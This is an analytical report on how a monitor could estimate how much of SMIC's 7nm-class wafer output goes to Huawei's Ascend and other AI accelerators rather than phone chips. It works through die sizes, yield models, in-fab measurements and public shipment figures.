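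A monitor also can't find the number of 7nm-class wafers by subtracting SMIC's sales from its output. SMIC's capacity and utilisation imply that it produced about 3.2 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the third quarter, but it sold 3.03 million. The difference is roughly 30,000 12-inch wafers a month, which is within the range of estimates for the whole 7nm class, but growing inventories, trial wafers or differences in definition might explain it.

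SMIC appears never to have published a separate revenue figure for 7nm-class chips. It last reported separate revenue for FinFET processes, which at SMIC include 14nm and everything more advanced, before the second quarter of 2020, according to the trade publication DIGITIMES. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* adds that SMIC combined its 14nm revenue with that of 28nm. SMIC's first known 7nm-class chip, the MinerVa bitcoin miner, began shipping in about mid-2021. DIGITIMES reported that SMIC then stopped breaking down revenue by process generation altogether, starting with its results for the first quarter of 2022, announced on 12 May of that year (SMIC, 2022).

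It still publishes wafer revenue by application, in five categories.

| Share of wafer revenue | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| Computers and tablets | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| Consumer electronics | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| Connected devices and wearables | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Industrial and automotive | 11.9% | 19.3% |

None of the five categories is for servers or data centres, and it is unclear from their names which one SMIC would count an Ascend wafer under. Each category also mixes process generations, so smartphone revenue could come from a Kirin processor on N+3 or from a power-management chip on a process several generations older. 凤凰网 calculates that smartphone revenue fell by about 10 per cent over the year, to roughly $440 million. Kirin production could still have grown if SMIC was making fewer of the cheaper phone chips.

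Revenue from computers and tablets has risen quickly, so that category looks more likely to include accelerators. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026), which covers Zhao's August briefing, reports growth of nearly 40 per cent in a single quarter and attributes it to AI demand and to SMIC moving capacity towards products in short supply. But it also reports that AI is increasing demand for chips made on older processes, such as those that manage power in servers.

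Zhao's later comments support the same conclusion. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that his examples of "AI-related chips" were BCD chips, specialty memory and controllers. BCD is a process that combines analogue, digital and high-voltage transistors on one chip, mostly for managing power. A note from the brokerage Everbright Securities, 付 and 王 (2026), *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, says SMIC moved capacity freed from phones and some consumer products to specialty memory and BCD. This shift could have happened entirely on older lines, so a monitor who heard only that SMIC had moved capacity from phones to AI might be wrong to conclude that Ascend was displacing Kirin, as it did in early 2024.

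Average revenue per wafer rose by about 11 per cent over the year, to $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent. More 7nm-class production would raise this figure, but so would higher prices or more specialty memory, so the increase doesn't show whether 7nm-class production grew.

### Does the process version separate the products?

If SMIC made phone chips on one process and accelerators on another, a monitor could calculate the AI share from the number of wafers on each. TechInsights' March 2026 assessment that N+3 would yield too poorly for large data-centre dies suggests a partial separation. If so, N+3 would carry only phone and PC processors, and all AI chips would be made on N+2. But N+2 would also carry older Kirins and the X90 laptop chip, so a monitor could exclude only the N+3 wafers from the AI count.

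If Epoch AI is right that the Ascend 950 shares N+3 with the Kirin 9030, AI and smartphone chips are not separated by process node. SemiAnalysis's claim that the Ascend 910B was made on both N+2 and N+3 also contradicts such a separation. Epoch AI expects the 950's 2027 successor, the 960, to stay on N+3 and the Ascend 970 to move to N+4 in late 2028.

The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. By Epoch AI's figures, the 910C's compute dies are about 665 mm² each and the 950's are about 400 mm², so TechInsights' objection is weaker for the newer chip. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) also discusses smaller dies, advanced packaging and a doubling of SMIC's wafer production as ways for China to compensate for its process limits.

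A teardown of an Ascend 950 would show fairly easily whether it is made on N+2 or N+3. Transistor gates repeat every 57 nm on N+3 and about every 63 nm on N+2, and standard circuit cells are 228 nm tall on N+3 and 252 nm on N+2, according to measurements in Ahmad and Wagner. These differences are visible under an electron microscope. In June 2026, however, Ahmad and Wagner still described teardowns of Ascend chips as future work. If a teardown confirms N+3, the process version will be of almost no use for separating phone wafers from AI wafers. If it shows N+2, a monitor could at least exclude the 950 from N+3 production, but would then need to know how many wafers SMIC runs on each process.

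The same measurements are becoming less useful for identifying the manufacturer. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, and chips Hua Hong makes on those processes should have nearly the same spacings as SMIC's. A teardown could then show which process was used to make an accelerator without showing which company made it.

### Huawei's own fabs and Hua Hong

Most public reports of dedicated capacity are about fabs outside SMIC. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that SiCarrier, a toolmaker created by Huawei, had raised $2.8 billion, and that the money was going into fabs dedicated to Huawei and staffed by its employees. They cited reporting that these fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. But they believed that SMIC was then still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips except those it got from TSMC.

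Later reporting makes such rapid growth look doubtful. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources described PengXinWei, one of the Huawei-linked companies, as a base for chip development and pilot production, according to TrendForce. Another, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, was aiming for chips more advanced than 10nm. Pilot lines are for getting a process working and usually make few wafers for sale. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion worth of equipment, by SemiAnalysis's account, but some of it was for taking apart and copying.

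A fab that works only for Huawei is not necessarily reserved for AI chips, because Huawei could also make its phone, PC and server processors there. A monitor would know from the fab's ownership that the wafers carry Huawei's chips, but telling Kirin processors from Ascend accelerators would be as difficult as it is at SMIC.

Hua Hong may come closer to a dedicated AI line, on a much smaller scale. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, a summary of a Reuters report, says the company can now make 7nm-class chips and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei reportedly helped set up the process. The only customer the article names is Biren, a Chinese designer of AI accelerators. The article says the line could conceivably focus on such chips, since cost matters less for them than for phone processors. If Biren were the only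 customer, nearly every wafer on the line would count towards AI.

If a fab made only accelerators, a monitor could estimate its accelerator wafer output from its capacity and utilisation, without identifying individual products. This works only if the fab has no customers for other chips and wafers cannot move between it and other buildings, as they may between SMIC's two linked fabs. A fab that made only phone chips would be just as helpful, because a monitor could subtract all of its wafers from the total.

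But a dedicated fab's output gives only a minimum for the AI share, unless every accelerator is made in such a fab. Suppose SMIC runs 60,000 7nm-class wafers a month with an unknown mix of AI and other chips, and a new fab runs 10,000 that are known to be for AI. The AI share of the combined 70,000 is at least 14 per cent but could be as high as 100. If the new fab's mix is also unknown, the minimum is zero and the monitor has another 10,000 wafers to account for.

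New fabs can also change what SMIC makes. Patel and colleagues expect Huawei's fabs to free capacity at SMIC for other designers, including Cambricon, and Liang and Li count 15 chipmakers seeking capacity on SMIC's 7nm-class lines. Suppose 20,000 of SMIC's 60,000 wafers carry Ascend dies, an AI share of 33 per cent. Huawei then moves that production to its new fab, and SMIC uses half of the freed capacity for Cambricon's AI chips and half for phone chips. A monitor with access only to SMIC would see AI production fall to 17 per cent of wafers, although AI production across both companies had risen from 20,000 wafers to 30,000, or 37.5 per cent of the combined 80,000.

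## What can die size tell a monitor?

A finished wafer of Kirin 9030 processors holds about 450 small dies, while a wafer for the Ascend 910C holds about 80 large ones. Anyone who can look at the wafer can see the difference without a microscope. Die size also largely determines how many working chips SMIC gets from a wafer, so a monitor needs it to convert between wafer counts and chip counts.

### Published die areas

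Most of the published die areas come from teardowns. Zuhair reports on a teardown of a server processor in *Teardown Reveals Huawei's Fastest Server Chip, the Kunpeng 930*. The table lists that processor's measurements beside those for Huawei's phone chips and accelerators.

| Chip | Use | Area of each die | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | Phone | 107 mm² | TechInsights |
| Kirin 9020 | Phone | 137 mm² | Epoch AI |
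| Kirin 9030 | Phone | About 140 mm² | Ahmad and Wagner |
| Kirin 9030S | Phone | 122 mm² | IT之家 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Phone | Two stacked dies, 121 mm² each | IT之家 |
| Kunpeng 930 | Server | Compute dies 252 mm², input-output die 312 mm² | Zuhair |
| Ascend 910 (made by TSMC) | AI accelerator | Compute die 456 mm² | Tom's Hardware |
| Ascend 910B | AI accelerator | Compute die 666 mm² | Tom's Hardware |
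| Ascend 910C | AI accelerator | Two compute dies, about 665 mm² each | Epoch AI |
| Ascend 950 | AI accelerator | Two compute dies, about 400 mm² each | Epoch AI |

The Ascend 950 matters most for current production, but its die size figure is one of the least certain. Epoch AI gives only an approximation, and there seems to be no published teardown to check it against.

The Kunpeng 930 may not be made on SMIC's lines. Zuhair and SemiAnalysis attribute it to TSMC's 5nm process, but TrendForce notes that some sources name a different manufacturer. One Chinese outlet mentions SMIC's N+3 process in connection with the chip. The number of compute dies per processor is also uncertain. Zuhair's article gives four, but it also gives 40 cores per die and 120 cores in total, which would imply three dies.

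Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690 are missing from the table because no die area for them appears to be public.

### From wafers to working dies

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

N = π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the die's area in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, which are a larger share of the total when the dies are large. For a 140 mm² die this gives 505 − 56, or 449 dies. For 400 mm² it gives 177 − 33, or about 143, and for 665 mm² it gives 106 − 26, or 80. The formula ignores the exact shape of the die and the unusable rim of the wafer, so real counts differ by a few per cent.

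Some of these dies will not work. The simplest yield model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A, now in square centimetres, then catches AD defects on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it catches none:

Y = e^(−AD)

At 0.2 defects per cm², an Ascend 950 compute die of 4 cm² has 0.8 defects on average. Its yield is e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent, so about 64 of the 143 dies work. The next table repeats the calculation at 0.1 and 0.4 defects per cm².

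| Defects per cm² | Good dies of 140 mm² | Good dies of 400 mm² | Good dies of 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 390 (87%) | 96 (67%) | 41 (51%) |
| 0.2 | 339 (76%) | 64 (45%) | 21 (26%) |
| 0.4 | 256 (57%) | 29 (20%) | 6 (7%) |

From the top row to the bottom row, the number of good dies per wafer falls by about a third for phone chips and about six-sevenths for 665 mm² dies. A monitor with a poor estimate of defect density can therefore still predict phone chip output fairly well, but could be wrong by a factor of seven about 910C output.

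By the same arithmetic, at 0.2 defects per cm² a wafer can supply either 32 Ascend 950s, which need two good compute dies each, or 339 Kirin 9030s. Each Ascend therefore displaces between ten and eleven phone processors, although it contains less than six times as much compute silicon as one of them. At 0.4 defects per cm² it displaces almost 18. Patel and colleagues gave this displacement as the business reason for SMIC's preference for phone chips in 2025.

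Stacking dies reduces the number of phones per wafer. At 0.2 defects per cm², a wafer yields about 413 good dies of the Kirin 9050 Pro's size. Each phone needs two, so a wafer's worth of silicon supplies at most 206 phones.

### What the reported yields imply

SMIC does not publish its defect density, but a monitor can calculate it from yield and die area using D = −ln(Y)/A. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* summarises a CSIS report that put SMIC's 7nm yield at 20 per cent for fully functional chips. If that yield applies to the 665 mm² Ascend die, it implies 0.24 defects per cm². A yield of 40 per cent has also circulated for the 910 series, which would imply 0.14 defects per cm².

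| Reported 910-series yield | Implied defects per cm² | Predicted yield at 400 mm² | Predicted yield at 140 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 38% | 71% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 58% | 82% |

So a process that wastes four in five of its largest dies can still make phone chips quite economically. Epoch AI gives a similar illustration, in which a 70 per cent yield on the 137 mm² Kirin 9020 (0.26 defects per cm²) implies a 12 per cent yield on an 800 mm² die. This does not confirm the 20 per cent figure, because Epoch AI assumed the 70 per cent.

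The CSIS figures agree with the formula for whole dies. In CSIS's calculation, 50,000 wafers a month produce 400,000 Ascend 910Cs. Each 910C uses two dies, so this takes 800,000 good dies, or 16 per wafer. At a yield of 20 per cent, each wafer must hold 80 dies, which is the number the formula gives for a 665 mm² die. The calculation assumes every wafer carries Ascend dies and seems to leave out packaging losses. CSIS's sources said only about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would reduce the total to 300,000.

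The yield is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* argued that a 20 per cent yield would make the 910B financially unreasonable to produce, and that the true figure was probably higher. That argument is weaker because Huawei has few other suppliers and strong political reasons to keep producing the chip.

Sources may also define "yield" differently. Bloomberg reported about 20 per cent for Cambricon's largest dies, but Tom's Hardware says the rejects can include dies that miss their speed or voltage targets, some of which could be used in lesser products. Huawei likewise sells the Ascend 950 in versions with 36, 32 and 28 working matrix cores, so a die with a few broken cores may still be saleable. If the 20 per cent covers only perfect dies, Huawei gets more saleable chips from each wafer than the figure suggests. If the rejects include dies that were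 merely too slow, the true defect density is below 0.24.

Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the Poisson model predicts. A common correction replaces e^(−AD) with (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a lower α means more clustering. With α at 2, a 20 per cent yield on a 665 mm² die implies 0.37 defects per cm², and the predicted phone chip yield falls from 71 to 63 per cent. A monitor should therefore treat an implied defect density as a way to convert yields between die sizes, and use the same model to infer the density and to predict yield from it.

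### Measuring dies inside the fab

Teardowns give the die areas of products on sale, but a monitor needs a measurement from the fab to find out what is on a particular wafer.

A camera above finished wafers could measure the width and height of the dies from the spacing of the strips SMIC leaves between them for the saw to cut along. These strips are usually no more than about 0.1 mm wide. The 910B's compute die measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, so an error of 0.1 mm in each direction would change the area by less than 1 per cent. For the smaller dies of the Kirin 9050 Pro, the change would be less than 2 per cent.

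A camera with 3,000 pixels across the wafer would be precise enough. Each pixel would cover 0.1 mm, more than 1,700 times the spacing between transistor gates on N+3, so the picture would reveal nothing about the process. It might reveal the chip's layout, because processor cores and caches can be several millimetres across. The layout of a chip already on sale is hardly secret, since Kurnal publishes far sharper photographs, but SMIC's customers would object more strongly to pictures of products they had not yet announced. To address that objection, the instrument could report only the two spacings and delete the picture, if the monitor and SMIC both trusted its software.

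The spacings would not identify the customer, the purpose of the chip or the number of dies that work. A camera would also undercount if SMIC bonded two whole wafers face to face before cutting them, because it would count one wafer where the fab had processed two.

A monitor could get die size from the fab's own inspection machines. Many optical inspection machines find defects by comparing each die with its neighbours, so their settings must include the die's dimensions and its position on the wafer. A monitor could read those numbers while the wafer was still in production, weeks or months before a camera at the exit would see it. But the same machines record where the defects are and at which step they appeared, and a competitor or a foreign government would highly value such a detailed record of SMIC's weaknesses. SMIC would therefore have good reason to release only the dimensions,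 which would leave the monitor relying on numbers that SMIC's engineers had entered. Fabs also often inspect only a sample of wafers.

**Wafer-test maps.** After probing every die on a wafer, a tester produces a file that gives each die's position and result. A monitor can estimate die area from the number of positions alone. About 450 positions suggests a die of 140 mm², and about 80 suggests one of 665 mm². The results also give the number of good dies, so the monitor doesn't need a yield model. But yield is commercially sensitive, and the file may also show how many dies fall into each speed grade. SMIC could blank out the results and leave the positions, which would protect the yield but still allow the area estimate.

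A test map covers only wafers that reach the end of production, and a separate company may do the testing. The map is also a file, which is easier to forge than a wafer. A camera would help detect a forgery, because the number of dies in the file has to fit the die spacing on the wafer.

Leaving some of the strips between dies uncut would defeat all of these methods. Cerebras, an American chip designer, makes a single processor from most of a wafer by running wires across the strips where the saw would normally cut. A designer could join four small dies the same way, and a monitor who saw only the wafer would record four small chips. To rule this out, the monitor would have to check a few dies after cutting.

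### Die size as a test for AI chips

Any die-size threshold between 140 and 400 mm² separates all the Kirin dies in the table from all the Ascend compute dies. The best choice within that range depends on what else SMIC makes.

If SMIC made the Kunpeng 930's dies, a threshold of 200 mm² would count both kinds as AI chips. A threshold of 300 mm² would count only the input-output die, and one of 350 mm² would count neither. But a higher threshold is easier to get under. The Ascend 950's compute die would have to shrink by half to fall below 200 mm², and by only an eighth to fall below 350 mm².

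False alarms could considerably inflate the reported AI share. If 30 of every 100 wafers carried accelerators, 10 carried large server dies and 60 carried phone chips, a monitor using a threshold of 200 mm² would report an AI share of 40 per cent instead of the true 30. If SMIC then doubled its output of server dies and made correspondingly fewer phone chips, the reported share would rise to 50 per cent with no change in AI production.

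Not every server processor would raise a false alarm. AMD builds some server chips from many small compute dies. Wccftech reports that these measure around 85 mm² in one generation and 155 mm² in the next, close to the size of a phone processor. If Huawei divided its server processors the same way and had SMIC make them, the size test would classify the compute dies correctly, but it might misclassify a large input-output die in the same package.

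A die-size test can miss accelerators because it measures one die at a time, while the transistor test described earlier adds up all the logic in a package. If Huawei divided the Ascend 950's compute silicon into four dies of 200 mm², each would be closer in size to a large phone chip. The test could also miss the 950's input-output dies, which may be much smaller than its compute dies.

Huawei's products show how quickly a die-size threshold can become obsolete. In 2025, a monitor who looked at the 910C might have chosen 500 mm², which left a comfortable margin on both sides. That threshold would have caught every 910C wafer, but a year later it would have missed every wafer of the Ascend 950's compute dies.

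Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to improve yield, since Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC than the 910C did. At 0.2 defects per cm², a wafer of 400 mm² dies contains 82 per cent more working silicon than a wafer of 665 mm² dies.

The incentive to use smaller dies weakens as the process improves. At 0.4 defects per cm², the smaller die triples the amount of working silicon, but at 0.1 it adds only 40 per cent. Some dies have also grown. The Ascend's compute die went from 456 mm² at TSMC to 666 mm² in the 910B, even though the number of AI cores fell from 32 to 25. Tom's Hardware thought the most likely reason was that SMIC's process is less dense. AMD's server dies nearly doubled in area between the two generations mentioned above. Smaller dies are therefore a response to poor yield, and SMIC's customers may return to larger ones if its yield improves.

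### How small could accelerator dies get?

The obvious way to defeat a size test is to make accelerator dies as small as phone dies. Packaging limits how small they can be, because smaller dies mean more dies per package, and each additional die is another chance to ruin the whole package.

The table below divides the Ascend 950's 800 mm² of compute silicon into different numbers of dies, assuming 0.2 defects per cm². The last two columns allow for packaging losses. One uses the 75 per cent survival rate that CSIS's sources gave for the 910C, which has two compute dies, and the other assumes 90 per cent. Both assume that each compute die carries the same independent risk of ruining the package, so packages with more dies survive less often.

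| Compute dies per chip | Area of each | Chips per wafer before packaging | If 75% of two-die packages survive | If 90% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 mm² | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 400 mm² | 32 | 24 | 29 |
| 4 | 200 mm² | 51 | 29 | 42 |
| 6 | 133 mm² | 60 | 25 | 44 |
| 8 | 100 mm² | 66 | 21 | 43 |

The best design at the lower survival rate has four dies of 200 mm². At the higher rate, designs with four to eight dies do about equally well. Even with poor packaging, a design with six dies, each smaller than a Kirin 9030, would give Huawei slightly more chips per wafer than its current two-die design. Wafer supply alone would therefore not stop Huawei from making accelerator dies the size of phone dies.

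Small dies have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Each needs circuits along its edges to exchange data with its neighbours. If these circuits took up 20 mm² per die, the four-die and six-die designs would both produce about 36 chips per wafer at the higher survival rate. At the lower rate, the six-die design would produce slightly fewer chips than the two-die design.

Links between dies are also slower and use more energy than wiring within a die. This matters more for an accelerator that divides one large matrix calculation among its cores than for a server processor, whose cores often work on separate tasks. Splitting the silicon also doesn't make more room for memory. Epoch AI explains that a die's memory and network connections sit along its edges. Cutting one square die into four smaller squares doubles the total edge length, but all of the added edge faces the other compute dies.

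Wasted memory may be the strongest reason to keep the number of dies down. At the lower survival rate, a quarter of two-die packages fail, compared with 44 per cent of four-die packages and 58 per cent of six-die packages. Each failure can destroy the HBM as well as the logic. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both regard HBM as the main limit on Ascend production, so a design that saved wafers but wasted memory would leave Huawei with fewer accelerators. The calculation probably overstates the losses from using more, smaller dies, because some packaging failures come from the memory stacks, whose number need not change. A packaging plant would also waste less memory if it could test the joined compute dies before adding the stacks. The 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM, avoids much of the problem.

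A designer who wanted the most accelerators from SMIC might therefore choose compute dies of around 200 mm², somewhat larger than any known Kirin. To avoid a size threshold as well, the designer could go down to 140 mm² and accept a moderate loss in performance and a more difficult package. Government penalties on large dies would add to the existing commercial incentive to use smaller ones.

Huawei's plans for the next few years suggest that it will put more silicon in each package, which does not require very small dies. Epoch AI notes that Huawei intends to double performance in each of the next two generations, the first of them on the same N+3 process, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies, more dies per package or both. Tom's Hardware estimated that a rumoured four-die Ascend 910D would have 2,660 mm² of compute silicon, assuming each die is as large as the 910B's, but said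 it could not confirm the figure. A chip with dies that large would be easy to recognise on the wafer.

Stacking could change this around 2030, when Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with LogicFolding, Huawei's method of splitting a circuit between dies bonded on top of each other. If SMIC bonds whole wafers before cutting them, it cannot choose which dies to pair, so some working dies will be bonded to defective ones. The Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies are the same size, which is consistent with whole-wafer bonding. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect density that gives a Kirin die a 70 per cent yield, about half of the two-die stacks would work, compared with about 1 per cent for 800 mm² dies. The same calculation gives one working stack in eight for dies of 400 mm², the size of the Ascend 950's. Huawei would then have to make its accelerator dies much smaller or wait for SMIC to reduce defects.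 At 0.1 defects per cm², 45 per cent of the 400 mm² stacks would work.

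## How well can the AI share be estimated from outside the fab?

SMIC does not publish wafer counts by product, but market researchers count Huawei's phones every quarter, and several groups estimate how many Ascend accelerators it produces. A monitor can convert the phone count to wafers and subtract the result from SMIC's total, or convert the accelerator estimate to wafers directly.

### Subtracting the phones

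Huawei shipped 46.8 million phones in mainland China in 2025, according to Omdia's *Mainland China’s Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025* (2026). IDC, a rival research firm, counted 46.7 million, according to Peng's *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot*. Huawei's sales grew by 19.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC data cited in Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). They grew by 17.3 per cent in the third quarter, when the Chinese market as a whole shrank by 15.4 per cent, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). If growth for the full year were 17 per cent, Huawei would ship about 55 million phones in China in 2026.

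It is harder to tell how many of these phones contain a Kirin. According to *麒麟归来三年，华为终端发货破亿* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Huawei says that Kirin chips support its Mate, Pura, nova and Enjoy lines. Those lines run from flagships to budget phones, so most of Huawei's phones should contain one. But Huawei's own total of more than 100 million Kirin devices between August 2023 and October 2026 looks low if most of its phones do.

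IDC's *Huawei and Apple bolster China’s smartphone market resilience* (2026) puts the Chinese market at 69.0 million phones in the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter market was probably between 58 and 69 million, since IDC's *China Smartphone Market Declined 4.0% in 2Q25* (2025) gives 69.0 million for a year earlier and the year-on-year decline was smaller than in the third quarter. If Huawei had about a fifth of the market in the first quarter, as it did in the next two, it shipped roughly 87 million phones in China from the start of 2025 to September 2026. A total of 100 million Kirin devices would then leave only about 13 million for the last months of 2023 and all of 2024, even though Huawei was China's best-selling phone brand at the start of 2024. Either many of its phones had other processors, or the true total is well above 100 million.

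A low estimate can start from Huawei's total of a hundred million devices in about 37 months, which is 32 million a year, or 38 million in 2026 with 17 per cent growth. A high estimate assumes that every phone Huawei sells in China has a Kirin chip, and adds a guess of 10 million for tablets, PCs and phones sold abroad. This gives 57 million devices in 2025 and 65 million in 2026.

A wafer yields about 390 good dies the size of the Kirin 9030 at 0.1 defects per cm², and about 256 at 0.4. Dividing the number of devices by each yield gives the number of wafers they need. The next table shows how many wafers remain after subtracting that number from the lowest and highest totals for 7nm-class wafers.

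| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin devices | 32–57 million | 38–65 million |
| Kirin wafers a month | 7,000–19,000 | 8,000–21,000 |
| All 7nm-class wafers a month | 20,000–45,000 | 20,000–60,000 |
| Left over | 1,000–38,000 | Less than zero to 52,000 |

For 2026, the remainder could be anywhere from zero to 87 per cent of the total. Combining the lowest total, the most phones and the worst yield gives a negative remainder, which is impossible, so those three estimates cannot all be right.

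Better phone data would help only a little. If a monitor knew that Huawei needed exactly 55 million Kirins in 2026 and that SMIC's lines had 0.2 defects per cm², it could calculate that the phones would take 13,500 wafers a month. Its estimate of the remainder would still range from 6,500 to 46,500 wafers, or 32 to 78 per cent of the total. Almost all of that range comes from not knowing how many wafers SMIC processes.

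The remainder is also only an upper limit on AI production. It includes any server, car or mining chips made on the same lines, and no volumes for these chips are public. If the total is a capacity figure, the remainder also includes idle capacity.

Stacked phone chips will make the subtraction less reliable. The Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026, needs two dies per phone. At 0.2 defects per cm², five million such phones would add about 800 wafers a month to the 2026 average. If Huawei used stacked chips in all 55 million phones, it would need almost 9,000 more wafers a month than with single dies.

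Huawei has left that possibility open. Xu Songyu, who manages its phone chip products, said that whether cheaper products use stacking would depend on what those products needed (李, 2026, *华为披露下一代麒麟芯片进展，已进入测试阶段*). He also described stacking more than two layers as one direction for future chips (王, 2026, *从回归到持续迭代*). A monitor would have to learn how many dies each new Kirin contains before using phone sales to estimate wafer use.

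### Counting back from the accelerators

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026: 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, and the 950DT is the version with HBM.

Each Ascend chip in the estimate has two compute dies, so the 1.07 million chips in the 950 series need 2.14 million dies. At 0.2 defects per cm², a wafer yields 64 good dies, so the series needs 33,400 wafers a year, or about 2,800 a month. The 910Cs need 860,000 dies. These are larger, and a wafer yields only 21 good ones, so SMIC would need another 3,400 wafers a month if it made all the 910C dies itself.

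Some packages fail after the dies have passed their tests. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent survive, and applying that rate to the logic dies raises the two figures to 3,500 and 4,300. The following table includes these losses.

| Defects per cm² | Wafers a month for the 950 series | Wafers a month for the 910C | Both, as a share of 60,000 | Both, as a share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 2,200 | 8% | 23% |
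| 0.2 | 3,500 | 4,300 | 13% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 7,700 | 14,900 | 38% | More than 100% |

The middle row is the most plausible, because the reported 910-series yields imply between 0.14 and 0.24 defects per cm². In that row, the 950 series alone takes 6 per cent of the high total or 17 per cent of the low one. These figures leave out the 950's input-output dies, whose area is not public. They may also overstate the number of wafers, since Huawei can sell dies with a few broken cores.

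Patel and colleagues reached a similar result in September 2025, writing that SMIC could produce more than a million Ascend dies with as little as a single-digit percentage of its capacity. At 21 good dies per wafer, a million 910-series dies a year take about 4,000 wafers a month. That is 9 per cent of the monthly capacity of 45,000 wafers they expected SMIC to have by the end of 2025, but 20 per cent of Nikkei's total.

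They also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month", which must be a slip. That many wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked. At 21 good dies per wafer, the output would be about 5 million a year, so they probably meant millions per year.

### Accelerators from other companies

Cambricon is the only other designer with both a documented process at SMIC and a published volume. According to Tom's Hardware, it aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s on N+2. The article does not give a process for the rest.

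If the Siyuan's dies are as large as the 910C's and 20 per cent of them work, the yield reported for Cambricon's largest dies, each wafer supplies 16 working dies. Making 300,000 chips would then take about 2,000 wafers a month if each chip has one die, or 3,900 if each has two, allowing for the same packaging losses. Cambricon may also deliver fewer chips than targeted, since SMIC would have to find the wafers and Cambricon the memory.

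IDC's 2025 shipment figures are the best public numbers for the rest of the industry. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million accelerator cards that year. Huawei shipped about 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin around 116,000 each. Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX each shipped between 3 and 5 per cent of the 1.65 million, or roughly 200,000 cards together.

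The story does not name the factories that made the chips for T-Head, Kunlunxin, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar. If SMIC had made one 910C-sized die for each of their cards, at Cambricon's yield, it would have used about 3,800 wafers a month. If other foundries made all the chips, SMIC used no wafers for them. A monitor therefore needs to know which foundry each designer used before adding that designer's chips to SMIC's total.

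### Stored dies and delays

Working back from chips to wafers assumes that SMIC recently made the dies in them. For the Ascend 910 series, that assumption fails badly.

Huawei obtained at least 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, and they fit both the 910B and the 910C. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B needs one compute die and a 910C needs two. If nearly all the 2024 units were 910Bs, the two years' shipments required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if 20 per cent were lost in packaging. The TSMC stock could have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years, provided that most of the dies worked.

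SMIC was also making Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though they expected many of the dies to stay unpackaged because Huawei lacked the HBM for them. That output would be up to 2.5 million dies, or almost 10,000 wafers a month at 21 good dies per wafer. The chips Huawei shipped in 2025 would have required about 7,200 SMIC wafers a month if all their dies came from SMIC, and none if they all came from TSMC. A monitor using sales data alone would therefore have underestimated SMIC's Ascend production in either case.

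The estimate of SMIC's output is doubtful. The same article says that with enough HBM, Huawei would have produced only 1.175 million Ascends in 2025, fewer than the roughly 1.5 million the article projects from SMIC's dies alone. It does not explain the difference.

If SMIC did make 2.5 million dies in 2025, Huawei ended the year with close to 3 million dies from both foundries in storage. The 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 need about 1.1 million dies, so Huawei could make all of them without SMIC starting any new wafers. The 910C column in the table above could therefore be zero.

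Finding such a stock from outside would be hard. Three million of these dies would cover about 2,000 m² if laid side by side, but in stacked trays they would fit in an ordinary storeroom, where no satellite could see them.

The Ascend 950 avoids part of this problem. Its compute die has a different, smaller design, so Huawei cannot use its stored 910-series dies in it. Unless Huawei has found another route to a foreign foundry, each 950 on the market points to recent production in China. Huawei can still store 950 dies, and is more likely to store those meant for the 950DT because that chip depends on scarce HBM.

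The delay between starting a wafer and finishing its chips also shifts some of the count from one year to another. If logic wafers take the five months that Epoch AI allows for memory wafers, the Ascends that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, so SMIC must have started many of the wafers for it in 2025.

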